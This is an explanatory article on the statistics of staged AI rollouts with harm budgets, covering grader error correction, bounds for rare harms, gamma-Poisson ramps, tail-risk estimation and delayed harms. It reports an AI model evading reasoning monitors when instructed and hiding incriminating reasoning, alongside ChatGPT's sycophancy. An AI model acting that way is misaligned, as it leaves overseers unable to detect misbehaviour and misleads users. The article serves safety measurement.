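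OpenAI could not have found the harm elsewhere in its data either. At the time, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, some of which may appear only after weeks of use. A comparison with the control group would have measured only the additional flattery, because the earlier version, which OpenAI went back to, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering.

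After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches on the basis of testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The ramp algorithm can use such a judgement only through its prior, where data from a few hundred satisfied users would soon outweigh it. A developer that wants its testers' judgement to count therefore has to let them stop a stage directly.

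### Ten false flags for every true one

Measuring how often sycophancy or any other harm occurs in conversations requires labelling far more text than people can read, so developers use automated graders. The graders' errors matter most when the harm is rare.

Suppose the new model does a certain kind of harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it flags all 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. There are about ten false flags for every true one, even though the grader classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly.

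A developer with a budget of 50 incidents would stop after about 45,000 conversations if it counted flags as incidents. By then the model would have caused 4 or 5 incidents, and the budget should have lasted for 500,000 conversations.

OpenAI's graders must be much better than this one. In the GPT-5.4 study, the rarest category had 2.2 flags per 100,000 replies, so even if every flag was false, the grader's false-alarm rate was only about 0.002%. But at that rate, a grader checking for a harm that occurs once in a million replies would still raise up to 20 false flags for every true one.

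The accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts is also not evidence that the graders are accurate, because OpenAI used the same graders for both the forecasts and the outcomes. A grader that misses most cases of some harm will miss them both before and after release, so the forecast will still look accurate.

Missed cases are the more dangerous error for a harm budget, because they let the rollout continue. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader in commercial use that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions. It caught about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and in one case it flagged nothing. A developer with such a grader might record 10 incidents when 50 had occurred.

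### What an audit has to read

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 that Rogan and Gladen devised for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Let s be the share of harmful conversations that the grader catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then

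harm rate = (flag rate − f) / (s − f).

In the example, the flag rate is 0.0011, s is 1 and f is 0.001. The formula gives 0.0001, which is the true rate.

The developer has to estimate s and f, though, by having people label some of the same conversations. Lee and colleagues derive how uncertain the corrected rate then is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

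Here p is the flag rate among n conversations, h is the corrected harm rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of conversations that people have labelled harmless and harmful. A grader can read almost any number of conversations, so the first term can become very small. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels are then enough for a 95% interval less than 0.1 wide. That is precise enough for a benchmark where a model gets a large share of answers wrong, but it is up to 1,000 times as wide as the harm rate in our example.

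For a harm this rare, nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from f. To know the harm rate to within half its value, the developer needs f to within 0.00005, and with 95% confidence that takes

m₀ = 0.001 · 0.999 · (1.96 / 0.00005)²,

or about 1.5 million harmless conversations read by people. The developer has built a grader precisely to avoid that.

Reading the conversations the grader flagged takes much less work, because the developer no longer has to calculate a small number of harmful conversations by subtracting one estimate from another of nearly the same size. About 1 flag in 11 is true, and a random sample of roughly 150 flags is enough to estimate that share to within half its value. Reading all 1,100 would give the exact number of true cases among them.

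Reading the flagged conversations doesn't show how many harmful ones the grader missed. To estimate s, the share it catches, the developer can run the grader on conversations already known to be harmful. If it catches 80 out of 100, s is about 0.8, give or take 0.08. The test set can have a much higher share of harmful conversations than real traffic, because Lee and colleagues' correction stays unbiased as long as the grader's error rates on harmful and on harmless conversations are the same in both. However, known cases may be easier to catch than those nobody has found yet, which would make the estimate of s too high.

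Searching the unflagged conversations avoids that assumption, but a purely random search is unlikely to find any harmful ones. If the grader caught only 20 of the 100 harmful conversations, the other 80 would be among 999,000 unflagged ones. A reader who checked 2,000 of those at random would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a better way to choose the sample, developed for content platforms. A model scores every item for risk, and riskier items get a higher chance of being sampled. Each violation in the sample then counts in inverse proportion to that chance. A developer could check one in ten of the 10,000 riskiest unflagged conversations and one in a thousand of the rest, again about 2,000 in all. If 60 of the 80 missed cases were among the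 riskiest, the developer would find about 6 of them, and each would count as 10. The estimate is right on average even if the risk score is poor. But the sample would probably miss the other 20 cases, and if it included one, that case would count as 1,000.

Human readers also make mistakes, and they are more likely to miss positive cases when those cases are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes this known bias in a study of people who label medical images. It recommends showing labellers a higher share of positive cases in the examples that come with feedback, asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then recalibrating the answers. An auditor faces a similar problem when ten in eleven flags are false.

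### When the new model changes the grader's errors

If the grader makes the same errors on both models, comparing the treatment and control groups cancels out the false alarms, apart from some added noise. But a new model may write longer answers or discuss sensitive topics more openly. If that raised the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, the treatment group would show 200 extra false flags per million conversations, twice the number of real cases in the example.

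According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), developers can measure the grader's errors once and reuse the result for every release only if the errors do not depend on the model under test. The paper also notes that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is barely better than chance, because s − f is then close to zero. It is safer to audit conversations from both groups at every stage, without telling the readers which model wrote them.

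The errors can also change in a way that makes the new model look better than it is. Several of OpenAI's graders look for dishonesty in the model's private reasoning, and they can detect it only if the reasoning reveals it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved, but the drop in flags alone could mean either that it misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect.

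### Traffic outside the count

Even a perfect grader can detect harm only in the conversations the developer gives it. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. Their graders also labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so they could miss harm that builds up over many replies.

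Most of these exclusions have a good reason, such as privacy or a technical limit, but they remove many of the users who get a new model first. These include the organisations that got GPT-6 Astra early and the developers who got GPT-6.2 Astra through the API. A forecast based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations doesn't describe either group well. The 54,000 coding tasks that OpenAI used for Astra are more representative, but OpenAI's own staff did them, and staff are probably better than most customers at preventing a coding agent from causing harm.

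OpenAI's live monitoring of Astra covers all external use that involves tools, including the agents missing from the earlier study. It does not cover every kind of harm.

Suppose graders cover 60% of exposures and find 30 incidents there. If the other 40% are equally risky, the total is 50. If they are five times as risky, because they include most of the agents with access to customers' files, the total is 130. A developer with a budget of 50 couldn't tell from the graded data alone whether it had just used up its budget or had more than twice as many incidents as the budget allows.

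Gaps can also bias the comparison between the two models, even when users were assigned to them at random. If the new model is better at reading documents, its users will attach more files, and a developer that drops every conversation with an attachment will drop more from the treatment group than from the control group. The remaining conversations in the two groups then no longer come from comparable situations. The developer can detect this without reading the excluded conversations, by comparing the share of traffic it left out of each group.

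The developer can ask customers to report incidents in the traffic it can't read, but it won't know how many they miss or choose not to report. A cap on exposures doesn't require these reports, so the developer could apply the harm budget to the traffic it measures and limit access for everyone else to a fixed number of users per stage.

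## Rare harms and what small stages can show

If the first stage of a rollout produces no incidents, the new model may be harmless, or the harm may be too rare to have shown up among so few people. The developer can't tell which from a small stage, even if it detects every incident. But it can use the number of exposures to calculate an upper limit on how common the harm could be.

### What a clean stage rules out

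Let p be the probability that one exposure causes the harm. If exposures are independent, the probability that n of them all pass without an incident is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean exposures, the harm could still affect up to 3 users in 1,000. Excluding a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean exposures. The first stage of the worked ramp has 13 users, so a clean result there could exclude only rates above 21%.

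If the grader catches only a share s of incidents, the limit weakens to 3/(sn), so a grader that catches one case in five raises the number of exposures needed for the same limit from 300,000 to 1.5 million. The limit also applies only to people like those in the stage, so finding no incidents among vetted users sets no limit on misuse by attackers. And if one fault can hit many users at once, n exposures carry less information than the formula assumes.

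Checking that a harm is rare can cause incidents, and the expected number doesn't fall as the harm gets rarer. If the true rate is p, then 3/p exposures cause three incidents on average, whether p is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. The information gained may justify three deleted files but not three deaths.

### Detecting a doubled rate

Many harms also occur with the old model, so the developer has to find out whether the new one causes more of them. With equal treatment and control groups, the number of users needed in each is roughly

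n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · (p_old + p_new) / (p_new − p_old)².

The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if they aren't. When the new rate is twice the old one, the formula reduces to 18.5/p_old users in each group, or about 1.9 million for a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000. Detecting a 10% rise would take 130 million in each group.

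By the time the developer detects the doubling, the control group has had about 19 incidents and the treatment group about 37. A developer with a budget of 10 incidents would have stopped earlier, after about 500,000 treated users. A control group of that size would have had about 5 incidents. If the two models were equally safe, the treatment group would still have at least 10 of the 15 incidents about 15% of the time. The developer would therefore have stopped the rollout before knowing whether the new model was more dangerous.

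The early stages of a ramp already have a control group much larger than the treatment group, which helps. If the control group is large enough to estimate the old model's rate precisely, about 900,000 treated users are enough. Last month's rate can't replace the control group, because misbehaviour rates vary too much from week to week.

### How common the harms are

Some developers have published rates that show which harms a stage could measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis:

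| Sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the per-user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the per-message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The per-user rates are three to seven times the per-message rates, so a developer that set its harm budget in one unit and counted incidents in the other would be off by that factor. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

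In a treatment group of a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. Most of them would presumably have been in crisis with either model, and their cases can hide the ones that the new model causes. Suppose the new model pushes 1 user in 10,000 into a suicidal crisis, raising the rate from 0.15% to 0.16%. The developer needs 1.9 million users in each group to detect the increase. If nobody had been in crisis before, 30,000 exposures without a crisis would have been enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

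Newer figures measure what the model does. In the GPT-5.4 study by Williams and colleagues, graders flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 for disallowed content about self-harm, 4.6 for extremism and 5.2 for mental health. To detect a doubling of the rate for self-harm, OpenAI would need about 500,000 replies in each group, which a service of ChatGPT's size produces very quickly. Some increases are much larger than a doubling, such as the rise in the measured rate for extremism from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1.

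Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the topic, with higher rates for relationships and lifestyle. These figures count conversations with the potential for harm, and the study did not establish how many users were harmed.

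Large companies can measure all of these rates within an ordinary rollout. But a rollout may be too small to measure a harm as rare as one deleted database in ten million sessions, or a harm that a small company has to find among a few thousand customers.

### Why the normal model fails

The ramp algorithm relies on an estimate of s², the variance of individual outcomes. Li and colleagues let the developer re-estimate it from the data before each stage, and say that this gave similar results in their simulations. But their simulated outcomes varied so much that any group of more than a few users almost certainly included users with different outcomes.

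With a rare harm, a whole stage can have identical outcomes. Suppose that each incident counts as −1, the budget is 10 incidents, and the first stage records none in either group. The calculation for the second stage then goes as follows:

1. Every outcome is 0, so the estimated variance s² is 0.
2. The posterior variance shrinks to 0 as s² does, so the algorithm now treats both averages as known exactly.
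3. Both posterior means are 0, so the expected harm is 0 for a stage of any size.
4. The condition for a safe stage becomes 10 ≥ 0, which is always true, and the algorithm gives the new model to half of the users.

A program might instead crash when it divides by zero, which would be the safer outcome.

Suppose each stage has a million users, the first stage gives 1,000 of them the new model, and this model harms 1 user in 1,000 while the old one harms nobody. The chance that none of the 1,000 is harmed is 37%. If that happens, the algorithm gives the new model to 500,000 people in the second stage and about 500 of them are harmed, 50 times as many as the budget allows. If a few control users have incidents and no treated users do, the algorithm can still expand the rollout this much, because the new model then looks better than the old one.

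This does not contradict the theorem, which requires variance estimates that aren't too low. A developer can avoid the jump by fixing s² at a cautious value. For a rare yes-or-no harm, the variance is almost equal to the rate, so the developer could set s² to the highest rate it considers plausible and not lower it after stages with no observed harm. But a normal distribution still describes small counts badly.

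### A ramp for counted incidents

The Poisson distribution describes how many incidents occur in a given number of exposures when each is rare and independent. For the unknown rate, the developer can use a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and is easy to update. Gamma(a, b) has a mean of a/b, as if the developer had already seen a incidents in b exposures. If a stage then has x incidents in m exposures, the posterior is

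Gamma(a + x, b + m).

In this example, the prior on the incident rate is Gamma(1, 10,000 exposures), which has a mean of 1 incident in 10,000 exposures. Ruin occurs at the tenth incident, and each stage may have a ruin probability of at most Δ = 0.005. For simplicity, the developer counts every incident under the new model, without subtracting any that would have occurred under the old one.

When a is 1, the probability of at least k incidents in the next m exposures is (m/(m + b))^k. The first stage therefore has to satisfy

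(m / (m + 10,000))^10 ≤ 0.005.

Taking the tenth root gives m/(m + 10,000) ≤ 0.5887, so m can be at most about 14,300. If that stage is clean, b rises to 24,300, and the same calculation allows 34,800 users in the next. Seven clean stages take the rollout to about 5 million exposures:

| Stage | Exposures in the stage | Total exposures | 95% upper limit on the rate after a clean stage |
|---|---|---|---|
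| 1 | 14,300 | 14,300 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 2 | 34,800 | 49,100 | 1 in 19,700 |
| 3 | 84,600 | 133,700 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 4 | 205,700 | 339,400 | 1 in 117,000 |
| 5 | 500,200 | 839,600 | 1 in 284,000 |
| 6 | 1,216,000 | 2,056,000 | 1 in 690,000 |
| 7 | 2,957,000 | 5,012,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |

The last column applies the rule of three to the real exposures plus the prior's 10,000. After each clean stage, the next can be 2.43 times as large. That factor depends only on the budget and Δ, while the prior sets the size of the first stage. Changing the prior to Gamma(1, 100,000) would multiply the size of every stage by ten.

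A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have allowed 24,700 users in the first stage. Under the gamma–Poisson model, a stage of that size has a 3.3% chance of causing ten or more incidents, over six times the tolerance. The normal distribution underestimates the risk because it gives less weight than the gamma distribution to rates several times the average.

Under this prior, a clean first stage has a probability of 41%, and seven clean stages in a row have a probability of only 0.2%. The developer should therefore expect incidents and know in advance how the ramp will respond to them. After x incidents, write q for m/(m + b), where b now includes all the exposures so far. The next stage is the largest for which ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q would give at least 10 − x heads with a probability of no more than Δ. For the second stage this gives:

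| Incidents in the first stage | Exposures allowed in the second |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34,800 |
| 1 | 20,400 |
| 2 | 13,200 |
| 5 | 3,600 |

A rollout's first incident cuts the next stage by 41%, whether it occurs in the first stage or the sixth, because it raises the estimated rate and reduces the remaining budget. An early incident also slows all later growth, from a factor of 2.43 per stage to 1.84. A rollout with one incident in its first stage and none afterwards reaches about 925,000 exposures after seven stages, compared with 5 million for one with no incidents.

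A single disputed case can therefore matter a lot. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Before the rollout, the developer should decide who will settle disputed cases, while nobody knows yet which answer would allow the larger stage.

The gamma prior can still be too confident. When a is 1, the prior probability of a rate at least 21 times the mean is less than one in a billion, yet OpenAI's worst forecast error was that large. Dividing b by 21 to allow for such an error would reduce the first stage from 14,300 users to about 680.

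### When one incident is too many

So far, every incident has used the same amount of the budget. Suppose instead that 1 incident in 100 is so severe that it exhausts the budget by itself. With the same prior, the probability of at least one such incident in m exposures is m/(m + 1,000,000). Keeping this probability below 0.5% limits the first stage to about 5,000 users instead of 14,300. The developer also has to guess the 1-in-100 figure, because measuring it would take hundreds of incidents.

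If any incident at all can exceed the budget, the limit on ruin becomes a limit on the probability of a single incident:

m / (m + b) ≤ Δ.

With b = 10,000 and Δ = 0.005, the first stage has 50 users. If no harm appears, the second stage also has 50, because 50 more exposures barely change an estimate already based on the equivalent of 10,000.

Dividing the rollout into more stages doesn't lower the chance of an incident, because the probability that M exposures all pass without one is b/(b + M) however the developer groups them. With a ruin tolerance of 5% for the whole rollout, M can be at most 526. To reach a million users, the developer would need a prior with b = 19 million, which means having evidence as strong as 19 million clean exposures before the first user gets the model.

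The result also depends heavily on the form of the prior. Suppose another developer is 96% sure that the failure cannot happen, and uses Gamma(1, 10,000) for the remaining 4%. The probability it assigns to any incident can never exceed 4%, so the 5% tolerance lets it release the model to everybody at once, while the first developer has to stop at 526 users. A small stage can't settle their disagreement, since 526 clean exposures would only lower the second developer's probability that the failure can happen from 4% to 3.8%.

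For harms this severe, a staged rollout can provide almost no evidence without risking an unacceptable amount of harm. The developer has to get evidence from offline work, or change the model or its safeguards so that the failure does less damage.

### Estimating failures before they happen

Ordinary offline sampling can miss rare events, just as a small stage can. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probability of failures they have rarely or never seen.

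Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model can answer the same request in many ways. A request that the model refuses today may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. This chance, which they call the elicitation probability, contains far more information than one refusal. They measure it for up to 1,000 requests, take the ten with the highest probabilities, and extrapolate to the worst request in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that

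−log(−log(elicitation probability))

should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−5. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If it shrinks by a sixth again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about 10^−4.2 and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−3.5, or 1 in 3,000. The developer can forecast this without finding any of those requests.

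To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast three quantities from small samples and compared the results with a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the elicitation probabilities:

| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 50-fold | 250-fold |
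| Share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level, from 1,000 requests | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Probability that at least one reply contains a particular harmful answer, from 1,000 requests | 20-fold | 320-fold |

When one incident is too many, the ruin limit depends on the quantity in the third row. A 20-fold error is large, but without a forecast the developer might not know the rate to within a factor of a thousand. The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate leads to a stage that is too large. The extrapolation underestimated the worst request's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

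Most of these tests used the probability of one sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the substance's keyword appeared anywhere in them. The typical error in that test was only about 1.5-fold.

The researchers extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, and always to requests from the same source as the sample. A rollout changes the source, because new users arrive and attackers adapt to the model. Using the method during deployment as well, as the researchers suggest, could reduce this problem. After each stage, the developer could measure elicitation probabilities for the newest requests and use them to forecast the next stage.

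Elicitation probabilities can be too small to measure by repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models and showed that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely reply, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

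To avoid generating 10,000 answers per request, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version.

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask in their own words.

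Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by training the unsafe version. Their method doesn't need any examples of the failure, so it can be used when nobody has seen one. They tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of its estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth.

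The models in those tests had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, much smaller than a flagship model. Also, the method estimates the risk for one fixed input, so to get a rate per exposure, the developer has to multiply that risk by how often users send such inputs. The developer may not know that frequency for a new feature.

The field is moving quickly, though *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as "still in its infancy". In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, without needing an unsafe version, and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparisons between methods should weigh underestimates and overestimates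 differently, because an underestimate can miss a real failure while an overestimate wastes auditing effort.

A developer could use such a forecast to choose b. Suppose it estimates a failure rate of 1 in 10 million but plans for 1 in 500,000, because the estimate could be 20 times too low. If it can tolerate nine incidents, a prior of Gamma(1, 500,000) allows a first stage of about 716,000 users, and the developer can correct the estimate in later stages. If it can't tolerate any, the same prior allows 26,300 users over the whole rollout, while a prior based on the unadjusted estimate would allow 526,000.

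## Harms that appear after the next stage has begun

A developer can correct a bad forecast during a rollout only if the harm shows up before the next stage starts. Li and colleagues size each stage from the outcomes of all earlier ones, and their formulas treat those outcomes as complete. If the model does something today that causes a user to lose her data next month, the algorithm counts her as unharmed. The ramp for counted incidents has the same weakness, because it treats a stage with no incidents yet as one that will have none.

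### Three reasons for a late count

Some harm takes time to develop. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening may come to depend on it over several weeks, though no single conversation causes the dependence. Other harm happens at once but goes unnoticed, as when a coding assistant deletes an archive that nobody opens until the end of the year. Reports of harm can also be delayed if the customer waits to complain or the support team is slow to tell the people running the rollout.

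Developers can shorten the delays in noticing and reporting harms. A daily check that files still exist would reveal the missing archive within a day, but checks can't shorten the time dependence takes to develop.

The developer may also be slow to act on what it learns. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers who worked on the OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people suggested nudging users in very long sessions to take a break. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company shelved the idea for months, until after reports of severe effects on some users.

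### One outcome in 256

Suppose a rollout starts with 1,000 exposures and the cumulative total doubles every week. One exposure in 1,000 causes harm, which appears exactly eight weeks later. By the time the first outcomes arrive, the total has doubled eight times, to 256,000, but the developer knows the outcomes of only the first 1,000. On average, one harm has appeared by then, and another 255 will appear from exposures that have already happened.

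If the developer stops the rollout that day, the incident count will still double every week for the next eight weeks.

In general, let cumulative exposures grow in proportion to e^(gt), and let d be the delay. At time t, the developer knows only the outcomes of exposures from before t − d, so

known share = e^(g(t − d)) / e^(gt) = e^(−gd).

For every incident the developer has seen, e^(gd) − 1 are committed but unseen. With a delay of eight weeks:

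| Time for exposures to double | Share of outcomes known | Unseen incidents for each one seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1/256 | 255 |
| 2 weeks | 1/16 | 15 |
| 4 weeks | 1/4 | 3 |
| 8 weeks | 1/2 | 1 |

Real delays vary, so the known share is the average of e^(−gD) over the possible delays D. Suppose the average delay is still eight weeks, but a harm that hasn't yet appeared has the same chance of appearing each week. With weekly doubling, the developer then knows about 15% of the outcomes, because some harms appear early. For a given average delay, the known share is lowest when every harm takes the same time to appear.

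The developer needs to know how the delays are distributed to work out the total from that 15%. Its own data will understate the delays, because most exposures are recent and so most of the harms it has seen so far appeared quickly. In this example, the observed delays average 1.2 weeks, although the true average is eight.

### Charging the harm at exposure

The developer can instead count the expected harm against the budget as soon as an exposure happens. Insurers similarly set money aside for accidents that have happened but haven't been reported yet.

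Let F(w) be the share of harms that appear within w weeks. An exposure that happened w weeks ago then counts as F(w) of a completed exposure and 1 − F(w) of a pending one. Let C be the sum of the completed parts over all exposures so far, and U the sum of the pending parts. If the prior for the incident rate is Gamma(a, b) and x incidents have appeared, the posterior is Gamma(a + x, b + C), and

expected unseen incidents = U · (a + x) / (b + C).

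The next stage of m users has to be small enough that the combined probability of ruin from the U pending exposures and the m new ones stays below Δ.

Take the earlier ramp for counted incidents, with a prior of Gamma(1, 10,000 exposures), ruin at the tenth incident and Δ = 0.005. As long as no incident has appeared, the condition is

U + m ≤ 1.43 · (10,000 + C).

The first stage still has 14,300 users. With a fixed delay of eight weeks, all of them are pending in week two and use the whole allowance, so nobody new can get the model. Their outcomes arrive in week nine, and if there are no incidents, the second stage can have 34,800 users. The seventh stage starts in week 49 instead of week 7.

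Smaller weekly stages would not avoid this limit. Adding 10,000 + C to both sides of the condition shows that total exposures, plus the prior's 10,000, can grow by at most a factor of 2.43 over any eight weeks, or about 12% a week. Splitting the same ruin tolerance across more stages would lower the factor further.

A developer that ignored the delay would run eight stages and reach about 12.2 million exposures before the first outcome arrived. Even if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the prior's average, those exposures would eventually cause about 122 incidents, when ten are enough for ruin.

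### Bandits with late feedback

*Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) studies a learner that can't tell a reward of zero from a reward that hasn't arrived yet. If the best option also has the longest delays, it at first looks worse than it is. With harm, delay has the opposite effect, and a model whose damage appears slowly looks safer than one whose damage appears quickly. The paper assumes that at most a share m^(−α) of outcomes take more than m rounds to appear. With α = 1, at most 1% of outcomes take more than 100 rounds, and with α = ½, at most 10% do.

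Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, make no such assumption. For K options, T rounds and a total delay of D, they prove a regret bound of order

√((KT + D) · ln K).

Suppose 10,000 users a week each get one of two models, and every outcome takes eight weeks, or 80,000 rounds, to appear. For a million users, the bound on total regret is about 235,000, ignoring constants, compared with 1,200 with no delay. The bound grows only with the square root of the number of users, so regret per user still shrinks towards zero as more users are added.

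That reassurance does not hold when exposures double every week. By the time one user's outcome arrives, the rollout has 256 times as many users as when that user joined. The total delay then grows with the square of the number of users, which makes the bound grow in proportion to the number of users, so it guarantees nothing. Thune and colleagues also give an algorithm that skips rounds with very long delays, but here it would have to skip nearly every round.

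Some outcomes never arrive. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) and *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays* (2022) allow for this by letting delays be infinite. Their regret bounds depend on quantiles of the delay, such as the time by which half of the outcomes have arrived, so the bounds still hold when a few outcomes are missing. The Thompson sampling paper assumes that an outcome's delay doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good or bad, in which case missing outcomes only make the sample smaller.

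That assumption is doubtful for harm to users, because the people who were harmed may be the ones who leave. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 returned. If 10% of those 439 had come to some harm, the number for the whole group could be from 44 to 787, depending on how many of the dropouts were harmed. The study adjusts for the dropouts with a statistical model of who returns, so the accuracy of the adjustment depends on that model.

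These bandit results also bound regret, but not the probability of exceeding the harm budget. Given enough time, a learner will find the better model, but it may have used up the budget long before the outcomes arrive.

### Early signals in place of late outcomes

To widen access faster than the delay allows, a developer needs an early signal that stands in for the late outcome. Statisticians call it a surrogate. Let S be the signal after a week and Y the harm after eight weeks. S is a valid surrogate if people with the same S face the same risk whichever model they used:

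P(Y | S, new model) = P(Y | S, old model).

The signal S then captures the model's whole effect on the harm Y, and the developer can learn how S relates to Y from past users, provided those users resemble the current ones.

An early surrogate can correlate strongly with a late harm and still mispredict its rate under a new model. Suppose that with the old model, 20% of users have very long sessions in their first week. Of these, 10% later become dependent, compared with 2% of other users, for an overall rate of 3.6%. With the new model, 30% have long sessions, so the developer predicts a rate of 4.4%. But the new model is also warmer, and 15% of its long-session users become dependent, while the rate among other users stays at 2%. The true overall rate is 5.9%, so the prediction leaves out about two thirds of the increase. The developer can't find this out before the late outcomes arrive,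 though it can check how well the same surrogate would have predicted dependence for earlier releases.

### What the trials of prolonged use found

Emotional dependence is a good test of surrogates because several research teams have followed chatbot users for weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a study in which OpenAI and MIT researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. An early version of the paper described some differences between conditions, but the revised abstract reports that the assigned condition had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. Heavy use was associated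 with worse outcomes in every condition.

On a five-point scale of problematic use, each additional point in the first week predicted 0.72 additional points at the end. A developer could use such an early score to find people at risk, but would still not know whether it could use the score to compare two models, because that depends on how the model changes both the early and late scores.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this more directly. They altered the internal activity of an open-weight model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and keen to bond. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11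 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

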